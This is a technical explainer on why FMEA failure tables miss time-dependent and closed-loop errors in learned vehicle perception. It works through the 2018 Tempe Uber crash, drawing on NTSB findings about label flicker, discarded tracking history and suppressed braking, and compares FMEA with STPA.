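# Time-dependent and closed-loop failures of learned perception that failure tables miss

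## What is a failure table, and what does a perception system do over time?

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to work out, before a product is built, how its parts could fail and what would follow. They record the results in a table, where each row describes one way a component's output or function can be wrong, called a failure mode, and traces the consequences up to the whole product and the people near it. The US military developed the method in 1949, Ford adapted it for cars, and the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a trade body, consolidated the car industry's version in 1993, according to *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018).

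Engineers now apply the method to automated vehicles, whose perception software turns camera, radar and laser readings into a list of objects around the vehicle. Much of that software is learned, meaning that developers train it on examples instead of writing out its rules. The software produces a new output many times a second, and the order and timing of those outputs can lead to a crash even when no single output looks serious.

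### From one failure to its effects

FMEA is an inductive method, in which the analyst starts from a single failure and works forward to its effects. In fault tree analysis, the best-known deductive method, the analyst instead starts from an unwanted event, such as a failure to detect an obstacle, and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide from the German car industry's association, sets out seven steps for analysing a design. A team first fixes the scope, lists the system's elements and the interfaces between them, and assigns functions to each element. In the fourth step, the team asks how each function could go wrong and links the malfunctions into chains of cause and effect. It then rates the risks, agrees on measures, rates the risks again and documents the result. The list of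 failures comes largely from brainstorming by people who know the system, so it covers only the states they know of or have modelled. The general international standard, IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), covers both software and hardware. Under it, the analyst identifies local effects, close to the failed part, and final effects on the whole system.

The table includes three ratings, each usually from 1 to 10. Severity (S) rates how bad the effect is, and occurrence (O) rates how often the cause or failure arises. Detection (D) rates how likely existing checks are to catch the problem, with a high number meaning that they will probably miss it. *Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis in the Engineering Design Process* (2021) assigns a severity of 9 or 10 to a safety issue, an occurrence of 5 or 6 to a failure in at least 1 of 1,250 cases, and a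 detection rating of 2 to 4 to a problem that a pass/fail or reliability test controls. The product S × O × D is the risk priority number, which runs from 1 to 1,000 and helps the team decide what to fix first.

Here is one row of the worksheet, with its columns listed down the page. The entries and ratings are illustrative and don't describe a real vehicle.

| Worksheet column | Entry |
|---|---|
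| Component and function | Object detector: output a box and a label for every pedestrian in the camera image |
| Failure mode | Detector misses pedestrian |
| Local effect | The next program in the chain receives no position for this pedestrian |
| Final effect | The vehicle does not brake and hits the pedestrian |
| Severity | 10 |
| Cause | Too few training images of people in dark clothing at night |
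| Occurrence | 5 (at least 1 in 1,250 pedestrians met) |
| Current controls | Test on labelled night-time images before release |
| Detection | 4 |
| Risk priority number | 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 |
| Action | Add night-time training images; add a second kind of sensor |

The final effect in this row is realistic. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives nearly the same example of a severe failure, in which a perception component misses an object completely, so the vehicle does not respond and collides at full speed.

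The numbers are the weak part of a failure table, because someone has to decide whether "1 in 1,250" counts frames, pedestrians or journeys, and then find data for it. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, did an FMEA of a vehicle's front camera, from the lens to the image processor. They listed causes and effects but lacked the reference data for credible risk ratings. Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, did similar work for NHTSA, the US road safety agency, on a system that keeps a car in its lane. They stopped at the column for causes because the system was a generic concept, with no data on frequencies or controls.

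When analysts do fill in the numbers for a learned component, the detection rating (D) can be the largest factor. In a worked example from medicine, *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) rated one error of a model that looks for lesions in scans of cancer patients as O = 3, S = 8 and D = 10, which multiply to 240. D was only 3 for a model that receives the wrong type of scan, because the output would probably look faulty, which is not true of an ordinary miss.

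Multiplying the three ratings also treats them as equally important, so a nearly unnoticeable fault can rank above a lethal one that has good controls. The joint AIAG and VDA handbook therefore uses an Action Priority, which gives severity the most weight. Its levels are high, medium and low, according to the corrections AIAG (2020) issued.

### One pedestrian, followed through the driving stack

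A driving stack is the chain of hardware and software between a vehicle's sensors and its wheels. Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) and takes ten camera images a second. A pedestrian 40 metres ahead is walking toward the car's lane.

A frame is a camera image together with the perception output that the software computes from it. The image goes to the detector, a neural network that outputs a box around each object, with a label such as "pedestrian" and usually a confidence score. A basic detector processes each image without using anything it computed for the previous one. This is a design choice, since some learned detectors take several recent images as input.

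The tracker then matches the new boxes to objects from earlier frames and keeps a record of each object, called a track. The system uses the track to calculate velocity, since a single camera image shows position but not motion. If the pedestrian is 2.00 metres from the lane in one frame and 1.85 metres away in the next, a tenth of a second later, the speed toward the lane is 0.15 / 0.1 = 1.5 metres per second. A track can also continue through frames in which the detector misses the object. In a scenario with a stopped car ahead, the tracker in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) drops an object only after nine missed detections in a row.

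Path prediction extends the track into the future. At 1.5 metres per second, the pedestrian reaches the lane in about 1.2 seconds, well before the car, which needs 2.9 seconds to cover its 40 metres. The label matters here too, because a pedestrian can stop or turn within a step and a cyclist cannot. Errors are harder to define at this stage than in detection. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) observed in *STEAM & MoSAFE* that a prediction has no ground truth when the system makes it, only a range of possible futures that it ought to reflect. A prediction that leaves out a plausible turn by another vehicle is an error even if that vehicle then drives straight on.

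The planner uses the predicted paths to compute the car's own path and speed, which in this case means braking. The controller converts the plan into steering and brake commands and corrects for any difference between the planned and actual motion. The car slows down, and the camera's position and speed when it takes the next image depend on everything the stack has just done.

Real stacks have more parts than this. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) analyses a generic highway system with separate algorithms for the lane, sensor fusion, other objects, the road, free space and the steerable path. The simple chain is enough to show where the system keeps memory.

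| Part | Output | What it keeps from earlier frames |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Image | Nothing, apart from settings such as exposure |
| Detector | Boxes, labels, scores | Nothing, in the basic design |
| Tracker | Tracks with positions and velocities | Past states of each object |
| Path prediction | Likely future paths | Usually the history in the track |
| Planner | Path and speed for the car | Often the previous plan |
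| Controller | Steering, brake and drive commands | Often the accumulated deviation from the plan |
| Vehicle | Motion | Its position and speed |

Memory can absorb an error. A tracker can keep track of a pedestrian through one missed frame, and if the car does stop braking for a moment, it can brake harder afterwards. Czarnecki and Kuwajima contrasted such a brief miss with one that persists as the car approaches, until no later braking can make up for it. But memory can also prolong an error. If a box jumps sideways for one frame, the tracker may compute a false velocity from the jump, and path prediction and planning then keep using that velocity after the box is correct again.

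### Wrong outputs, open loop and closed loop

A missed detection, or false negative, occurs when the output for a frame lacks an object that is present. A false detection, or false positive, occurs when the output includes an object that isn't there. In a misclassification, the detector finds the object but gives it the wrong label. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) treated missed detection and misclassification as failure modes of a camera-based detector, of the kind that a designer can identify by FMEA.

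Each of these definitions needs only one frame, and none of them determines whether the error is dangerous. *The missing link* (2021) pointed out that a missed vehicle may be hazardous if it is close to the car but harmless if it is far away. The paper therefore moved from single errors to patterns of errors, such as all missed detections within 20 metres of the car. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) added time. Its sample requirement for pedestrian recognition applies to any sequence of N images, and the developer has to set N for the application. The sample row above has no cell for N.

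How long an error lasts and what it leads to also depend on whether the system's actions affect its later input, as they do in a closed loop. In lane centering, for example, the system measures how far the car is from its intended line and steers to reduce that distance, and the steering changes the next measurement. Open-loop evaluation scores outputs on recorded data, which the system's actions cannot change.

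Ceccarelli and Secci ran experiments of both kinds. They first altered street images from KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives, to imitate camera failures such as a broken or dirty lens. They ran six object detectors on these images and measured how far the detection scores fell. This test was open-loop because missing a car lowered a detector's score but didn't change the next recorded image. They then injected camera failures into a simulated self-driving car. If that car misses an obstacle, it may not brake, and the obstacle will be closer in the next image than it would otherwise have been.

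### Danger when nothing has broken

A perception system can fail without a fault in the ordinary sense, such as a cracked lens. A detector that misses a pedestrian in dark clothing may have sound hardware and no programming mistakes. The lane-centering study for NHTSA followed ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctioning electronics, so it excluded perception failures and poor lighting from its scope.

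The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) addressed this remaining danger in ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, often shortened to SOTIF. The standard concerns hazards that come from a function's own insufficiencies, which are either gaps in its specification or limits in its technical performance, such as a sensor's range being too short. An insufficiency may have no effect until a particular circumstance on the road, called a triggering condition, activates it. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The standard names machine learning as a technology to which these concerns apply in particular. It is still in its first edition, and ISO began a study of the working draft of the second in July 2026.

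ISO 21448 thus includes the missed pedestrian in the safety analysis even though no part is defective. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argued that it still lacked the concepts to describe errors that become hazardous only as a sequence. In learned perception and the planning that depends on it, such errors take the form of flicker, latency and oscillation. Flicker is a change of label, box or existence between frames that nothing in the scene explains, as when the same person is a pedestrian in one frame, a cyclist in the next and absent from the third. Latency is the delay between an event and the system's use of information about it. If the delay is long enough, even an accurately drawn box marks a place the pedestrian has already left. Oscillation occurs when the planner keeps switching between options, such as braking and releasing the brake, although each choice may be reasonable for the frame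 it was based on.

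## How did changing labels contribute to the 2018 Tempe crash?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system tracked her until the car hit her. During that time, the software repeatedly changed her label but never classified her as a pedestrian.

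The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the sequence of events from the car's recorded data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a Volvo XC90, belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group and carried Uber's own automated driving system, which was still under development. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

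### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was travelling north at about 45 mph (72 km/h) in the right-hand of two through lanes. Herzberg was walking across the road from the median on the car's left, at a place without a crosswalk. Before reaching the car's lane, she had to cross the area where two left-turn lanes begin and then the left through lane.

The system combined data from radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. It then assigned most objects a goal based on their label and location. For example, a vehicle in a travel lane usually got the goal of following that lane. The system predicted an object's path from this goal and from its tracking history, the record of its past positions.

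The table below gives the label and the predicted path at each change. Each entry holds until the next one.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, next to the car |
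| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and the left through lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its path |

The radar estimated Herzberg's speed when it first detected her, but the system lost that estimate 0.4 seconds later, when the lidar detected her and the software treated her as a new object. At 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in the car's lane. The software took her for a stationary object and planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking toward. Within 0.3 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the system recognised an emergency only then.

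### How the software lost her motion

Two design rules explain much of the table. When an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history to predict its path. The software also assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it treated the object's current position as fixed. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, the system did not consider such an object a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.

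Under these rules, the software predicted that the woman crossing the road would stay out of the car's lane. When it labelled her "other", it treated her as a stationary object beside the lane. When it first labelled her "vehicle" or "bicycle", it had no record of her earlier movement under that label and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When the label lasted a little longer, it treated her as a vehicle or bicycle travelling north in the next lane.

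A rough calculation from the road's dimensions shows that a straight-line prediction from the pedestrian's earlier positions, made nearly four seconds before impact, would have put her in front of the car. At the first detection she was about 3 metres from the median curb. By 3.9 seconds before impact she had just entered the left through lane, which began about 6 metres from the curb, so she had covered about 3 metres in 1.7 seconds, or about 1.8 metres per second. At that speed she would cross the 4.1-metre lane in 2.3 seconds and reach the car's lane about 1.6 seconds before impact. The lidar detected her partly in that lane 1.5 seconds before impact.

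The software also predicted the wrong path while the label was steady. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact the label stayed at "bicycle", which gave the software about a second to build up a new history, but it still predicted that the bicycle would continue along the left lane. A steady label can therefore also lead to a wrong path if the software assigns the wrong goal with it. The NTSB noted that path prediction was complex and depended on more factors than the recorded table includes.

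Even the correct label would not have guaranteed a correct prediction, because the software could not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's observed velocity, but only if it kept detecting that person and labelling them as a pedestrian. The NTSB gave three reasons why the system predicted the wrong path: it never identified her as a pedestrian, it dropped her history when the label changed, and it could not assign her the goal of jaywalking.

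Uber could have foreseen that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The company trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and they told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

### One second without braking

The system's braking rules worsened the effects of the late recognition. The software defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require deceleration above 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or jerk, the rate of change of deceleration, above 5 m/s³. Limiting jerk keeps the brakes from coming on too abruptly.

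In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second. It used this time to check the hazard and calculate another path, while the operator had a chance to take over. The operator received no alert when the second began. Uber told the NTSB that it was worried the system would detect a danger that wasn't there and make an extreme manoeuvre.

If the danger remained after that second, the software checked whether braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, but did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

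Under these rules, the system could do little about an object it recognized late. If avoiding the object already required harder braking than the limits allowed, it would require even harder braking a second later if the object stayed in the car's path. Unless the object moved away or the system found a way around it, the system would issue an alert and slow the car gently.

The following illustrative calculation estimates how early the system would have had to start braking. It starts from 44.6 mph, or 19.9 metres per second, and assumes that the car had to stop completely before reaching the point of impact.

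1. With jerk limited to 5 m/s³, the deceleration takes 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s².
2. In those 1.4 seconds the car loses ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 metres per second of speed. It travels 19.9 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³ / 6 = 25.6 metres.
3. The car is now moving at 15.0 metres per second. At a constant 7 m/s², it needs another 15.0² / (2 × 7) = 16.1 metres to stop.
4. The total is about 42 metres, which the car covers in 2.1 seconds at its original speed.

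Braking therefore had to begin about 2.1 seconds before impact. At that moment the software had labelled Herzberg as a bicycle and predicted that she would stay in the left lane. It recognised the emergency 0.9 seconds later. (The NTSB's report also contains a figure of 2.1 seconds, but that is the time the car would take to come to rest under its hardest braking, at 0.92 g.)

The limits on braking themselves greatly reduced how much the car could slow in the time available. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from the point of collision, based on its recorded speeds. If it had begun braking at once within its limits, it would have struck the pedestrian at roughly 35 mph instead of 39. Tempe police determined that the car could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43.2 mph in about 21 metres if full braking force were available instantly.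 Brakes take a moment to build up force, so even with full braking the car would probably still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

The one-second suppression period lasted until 0.2 seconds before impact. The software then sounded its alert and planned a gradual slowdown, although the NTSB could not tell from the data whether the slowdown began. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car had slowed to 39 mph when it hit Herzberg, but it was already slowing for a right turn on its planned route.

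### No recorded failure

The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Uber had recalibrated the sensors five days earlier, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance. Uber had designed the software to discard an object's tracking history, treat the unknown object as static and suppress braking, as it did in the crash. In ISO 21448's terms, the missing goal for jaywalkers was a gap in the specification.

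Uber changed several of these rules before it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018:

| Function | At the time of the crash | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking history when the label changes | Discarded | Kept and used to predict the path |
| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | No goal of crossing | Crossing is a possible goal |
| Braking in an emergency | Suppressed for one second | No suppression |
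| Collision that braking can't prevent | Alert and gradual slowdown | Emergency braking to reduce the impact |
| Jerk limit | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |

With the maximum deceleration kept at 7 m/s², the higher jerk limit alone reduces the stopping distance in the same calculation from 42 metres to about 32, and braking can begin 1.6 seconds before impact. Uber reported that false alarms had not increased since it removed the suppression. However, it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this result is weak evidence about the 45 mph roads where the old rules had applied.

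### Would other software have prevented the crash?

Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through a version of its software from September 2018. According to the company, this version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It correctly predicted that she would cross and began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, which prevented the crash in the replay.

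This result doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the tracking history, because the new version contained all the changes described above and others, and it labelled her correctly from the start. A fairer test would change only the old rule and keep the same sequence of wrong labels. The NTSB did not report such a test.

In a different simulation, Volvo tested the XC90's factory-installed emergency braking system. Uber had set this system to switch off whenever Uber's own software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake module could not prioritize between competing braking commands.

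Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at a constant speed. These assumptions are generous for a night-time crossing, especially since Uber's system had failed to label her correctly. Volvo's stated speed range for pedestrians also ended at 43 mph, about the car's speed in the last seconds.

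A physical test gives the result some support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the speed of the crash toward a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

In the simulation, Volvo's system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software recognised the emergency. It could still prevent most of the collisions because the car did not have to stop, only slow down enough for Herzberg to walk out of its path. The 2.1 seconds calculated above are therefore the deadline for a full stop under Uber's limits, and a car that brakes harder can avoid a moving pedestrian with less warning.

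### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system as the probable cause of the crash, not the changing labels. It attributed that failure to her phone, which was streaming a television show and had distracted her throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward the bottom of the centre console, where she had placed the phone. Her last glance down began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds, nearly the whole period in which the software was relabelling Herzberg.

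An attentive operator would probably have had enough time to prevent the crash. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, when Herzberg had just entered the left through lane, and the streetlights lit her path well enough for a driver to see her. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and begin responding in time.

The investigators also said that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, particularly when it seldom fails. Uber had made the task harder in the autumn of 2017 by cutting the crew of each car from two operators to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but Uber rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture.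 It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from the kinds of limitations its system was known to have, including its inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path. The agency expected such errors from a system under development, but it criticized Uber for removing or weakening the safeguards that could have caught them, such as the second operator and Volvo's emergency braking. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, Uber had a technical team for system safety but no separate division for operational safety and no formal safety plan.

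The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Prosecutors had originally charged her with negligent homicide. The NTSB had recommended that Uber's self-driving group finish setting up a formal safety management system. Another developer had bought the group by the time the NTSB closed that recommendation in April 2024, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

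## Why can a worksheet row not hold such a failure?

A worksheet row describes a wrong output, but the same wrong output can occur in a trajectory (the whole sequence of the vehicle's states and actions) that ends in a collision and in one where nothing happens. In the Tempe crash, what Uber's software did each time the detector's label changed was a contributing factor. Even an accurate row for "detector labels a pedestrian as a bicycle" would have left that out.

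This mismatch could suggest that time cannot be included in an FMEA, that engineers usually leave it out, or that no table could list every dangerous sequence. The evidence for each claim is different.

### One row, several severities

In the sample worksheet, "detector misses pedestrian" had the highest severity, 10. An illustrative calculation shows how much the outcome depends on when the miss happens. A car travels at 50 km/h toward a pedestrian standing in its lane, and the detector misses the pedestrian for one second, or ten frames. The calculation assumes that the tracker does not fill in the missing detections, and that the car keeps its speed until detection resumes and then immediately brakes at 7 m/s².

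| Distance when the gap begins | Outcome of a one-second gap | Longest gap that still lets the car stop in time |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | The car stops 12 m short | 1.9 s |
| 25 m | The car hits the pedestrian at 22 km/h | 0.8 s |
| 15 m | The car hits the pedestrian at 48 km/h | 0.1 s |

In all three cases, the detector makes the same error, leaving the pedestrian without a box for ten frames. But if the car had already slowed to 30 km/h at 25 metres, it would stop about 12 metres short despite the gap. A tracker that drops an object only after nine missed detections in a row would hide most of the gap from the planner. The severity therefore depends on the distance, the car's speed and the settings of other programs, none of which is a property of the detector's output.

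Analysts usually deal with this by rating the worst case. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) does so for a collision-avoidance braking system. This is cautious about severity, but the team then multiplies the worst-case severity by an occurrence rating that counts every miss, including the harmless ones. The result combines the severity of a long detection gap close to the car with the frequency of short gaps far away, so it misstates the risk of both. An analyst can split the row by distance and gap length, but each new row then describes a sequence of outputs in a situation rather than a single output.

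The occurrence rating also does not reflect the order of failures. A detector that misses 100 of 1,000 frames gets the same rating whether the misses are spread evenly or come in one run of ten seconds. VDA also warns that software lacks the reliable failure probabilities available for hardware. Developers can measure a learned detector's error rate on labelled images, but the result is usually an average over frames, which again leaves out their order.

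The detection rating depends on what the existing checks cover. A check on single outputs can catch an impossible box, such as one around a pedestrian ten metres tall, but not a change from "bicycle" to "other", because both are valid labels for something that could be on the road. Detecting that change requires a check that compares outputs over time, and a team rating a row about one wrong label has little reason to ask whether such a check exists.

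### A failure between two components

The rows of a table also separate one component from the next. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) describes a convention from the joint AIAG and VDA handbook. The analyst treats a wrong input to a function as a failure of the preceding function and analyses it there. This prevents the team from counting the same error several times.

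It can also hide a failure like the one in Tempe. Consider a tracker that discards an object's history whenever the label changes. Correct labels don't change, so an analyst who assumes correct input has no reason to list this rule among the tracker's failures. Among the detector's failures, labeling a vehicle "other" for half a second looks minor because the box is still in the right place. The error becomes dangerous only because it makes the tracker discard the vehicle's history.

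Sulaman and colleagues say that a general limitation of FMEA is that it covers only a single cause of an effect. Fault tree analysis can combine causes using an AND gate, which represents conditions that must all hold for the event above it to occur. But an ordinary AND gate does not record how long each condition lasts or which came first.

A careful team could still find this failure with FMEA by linking malfunctions across components, from "label changes repeatedly" to "tracker loses the history" to "vehicle brakes too late". However, someone has to enter the repeated label change as a failure mode first.

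### The time concepts engineers already have

To help teams do so, the AIAG and VDA handbook lists seven ways a function can fail: it can be absent, partial, degraded, intermittent, unintended, excessive or delayed. Degraded means that performance declines over time, and intermittent means that the function starts and stops at random. Campean and colleagues note that the delayed and excessive categories were new in this handbook, and that the delayed category lets engineers include timing requirements in the analysis. They propose adding an "early" category, because teams might otherwise classify the same early output differently. A similar list in Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, includes functions that are erratic or unstable, too late or too soon.

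Under the handbook's list, a team can enter flicker as an intermittent function and a late result as a delayed one, so FMEA does not exclude time-dependent failures.

These categories are broad, though. A detector that loses a pedestrian in every tenth frame fails intermittently, and so does one that loses the pedestrian only in the last second before the car arrives. Campean and colleagues distinguish failures that affect one or several instances from those that last through a whole sequence of repeated events. This helps, but "several instances" still covers both detectors.

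Correct information that arrives late raises a different difficulty. Campean and colleagues say a team could call this an intermittent function if the system can compensate for the delay, or no function if the delay is significant. They accept that engineers can make this judgement in practice but find it problematic as a method. One reason is that the analyst would need to know the effect of the delay before naming the failure mode, whereas FMEA is meant to work from the failure mode to its effect.

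The handbook also contains a supplementary analysis, FMEA-MSR (monitoring and system response), which covers the vehicle while its owner is using it. The team rates how often a failure arises in operation (F) and how well the system can detect it and respond (M). If the response works, the failure may have a milder effect and a lower severity. For example, if a monitor counts label changes and slows the car when there are more than three in a second, the team would naturally use an FMEA-MSR row to assess that monitor, including whether it acts soon enough.

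But the team must already know which pattern of changes the monitor should catch. VDA points out that FMEA-MSR, like FMEA itself, covers only known states. A monitor that checks each output separately might deserve a good M rating for catching impossible boxes but would still miss a failure spread across a series of plausible labels.

ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctioning electronics, defines the fault tolerant time interval as the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism intervenes. Engineers design the safety mechanisms to detect the fault and respond within that interval. This works for a camera that loses power, because the fault begins at a definite moment and the images stay missing until the system responds.

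Flicker often has no such starting point. Suppose the interval is 0.8 seconds for a pedestrian walking toward the lane. The detector misses the pedestrian for 0.5 seconds, finds them in one frame and then misses them for another 0.5 seconds. Neither gap exceeds the interval. But if the tracker drops the pedestrian during each gap, the single frame between them provides a position and no velocity. For more than a second, the system then can't use the pedestrian's motion to predict their path.

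The available time also depends on the situation. In the illustration above, it fell from 1.9 seconds at 40 metres to 0.1 seconds at 15 metres. An engineer who wants one interval for all situations has to choose the shortest, which allows for only one missed frame at ten frames a second. The interval also starts when a fault occurs, but a detector can miss someone without having a fault.

### What published analyses contain

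The VDA guide of November 2025 reflects how a major car industry assesses its own methods. Its introduction says that the latest version of FMEA has limitations for risks caused by software. According to the guide, FMEA's restriction to known states matters especially for software, which can have complex state transitions and emergent behaviour.

The guide nevertheless rates both FMEA and FMEA-MSR as "suitable" for software-based functions, including AI models. It rates fault tree analysis as applicable only to a limited extent. These judgements are compatible if "suitable" means that FMEA is good at finding the failures of functions whose states a team can list, not that the table will be complete.

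Two worked examples in the guide show when a row for time is enough. One uses HAZOP on a phone app that unlocks a car. In HAZOP, the team applies prompts such as "more" or "delayed" to each function. The row for "delayed" lists network latency as a cause, a door that opens late as the consequence, and a timeout and a message to the user as proposed measures. One row is enough here because a late signal has much the same effect each time.

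For the other example, a system that helps a driver stay in lane, the guide uses a review of the software architecture instead of a failure table. The review considers a warning that the camera has failed, which must appear within 100 milliseconds, and the risk that false alarms will switch the system off unnecessarily. It recommends a plausibility check over several frames. The guide therefore accounts for misleading single frames, but through a different method from the failure table.

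Sulaman and colleagues provide a closer comparison, because they applied both FMEA and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to the same system. In STPA, the analyst starts from the losses to avoid, models the system as a set of control loops, and considers whether each command or signal would be dangerous if it were missing, wrong, too early, too late, out of sequence or stopped too soon. One might expect analysts to find more timing failures with these prompts than with FMEA.

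The researchers analysed a system that warns the driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher had analysed it with STPA in an earlier study. A second then did the FMEA from the same documents without looking at the earlier results. The two analyses took about equally long, and the researchers then matched the hazards from both.

| Result | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
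| Hazards found | 21 | 22 |
| Hazards with a match in the other analysis | 13 | 11 |
| Hazards found by this method alone | 8 | 11 |

The two analyses together produced 30 distinct hazards. The paper's text reports 13 common hazards and 9 found only by STPA, but its detailed list shows 11 found only by STPA. The counts differ because two of the STPA hazards each match two FMEA hazards. Sulaman and colleagues found no clear difference in the types of hazard the two methods identified and concluded that the methods complement each other. STPA gave more detailed causes, including delayed communication, while FMEA gave risk ratings.

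The FMEA has one row for object detection, with the failure mode "erroneous radar and camera". The row does not distinguish a missed object from a false one, or a brief error from a lasting one. Its risk priority number is 18 on a scale that goes up to 125, and only one of the 21 rows has a lower number. In the same table, "frequent restarts of the system" has a risk priority number of 60. Frequent restarts are a failure over time, so the analyst could include time in a row, and did so for the computer but not for perception.

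STPA did little better on this point, despite its prompts about timing. For all 14 commands and signals, the analyst assigned "too late" to the same hazard as "not provided" and marked "out of sequence" as not applicable. As a result, a late detection counted as a missing one, and a detection that comes and goes did not appear. Prompting an analyst about time evidently doesn't guarantee that they will find a failure that unfolds over time. The study used one analyst for each method and a deliberately simple system, so it can't show which method would do better on a modern driving stack.

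An experiment with more participants found another advantage of STPA. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students apply FMEA, fault tree analysis and STPA to the software of train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Students using STPA identified more distinct safety requirements but needed more time. The experiment counted requirements of every kind, so it does not show whether the extra ones concerned timing. None of the three systems relied on learned perception.

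Salay and colleagues also adapted FMEA to machine-learned classifiers in 2019, calling their version CFMEA. *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes it as a way to identify failure modes and risk levels in the perception models of automated vehicles. CFMEA deals directly with the learned component, which the collision avoidance study covered in one row. But a classifier assigns a label to an input, so the natural failure mode is one wrong label, and an analyst has to add any pattern of labels separately. Salay and other researchers later worked from the vehicle downward in *The missing link*, which offers a template for a safety argument that connects the safety of the whole vehicle to the requirements on its perception.

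The ML FMEA moves the analysis to an earlier stage. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) divides model development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the model in use, and lists possible failures and remedies for each. For example, if data collection takes too long, the model may learn from images of the wrong season, and if sensors are badly synchronised, their recordings may not match.

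These entries concern time during development, not the order of the finished model's outputs. One entry, in which Schmitt and colleagues warn against relying on a single metric when analysing a model, could still help with flicker. A team could use that row to record that it had measured accuracy per frame but not stability between frames. Schmitt and colleagues left demonstrating the benefits of their method on a real project to future work.

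These examples support the claim that engineers usually leave out the order and duration of perception errors, but the examples are few, and most come from researchers or guidebooks. Manufacturers seldom publish the worksheets for their products, so the claim is likely but unproven.

### Too many sequences to list

No table could list every sequence, because there are too many. If a detector either finds or misses a pedestrian in each frame, three seconds at ten frames a second allow 2³⁰ sequences, or more than a billion. If each frame can instead have one of Uber's four labels or no detection, a single second allows 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million.

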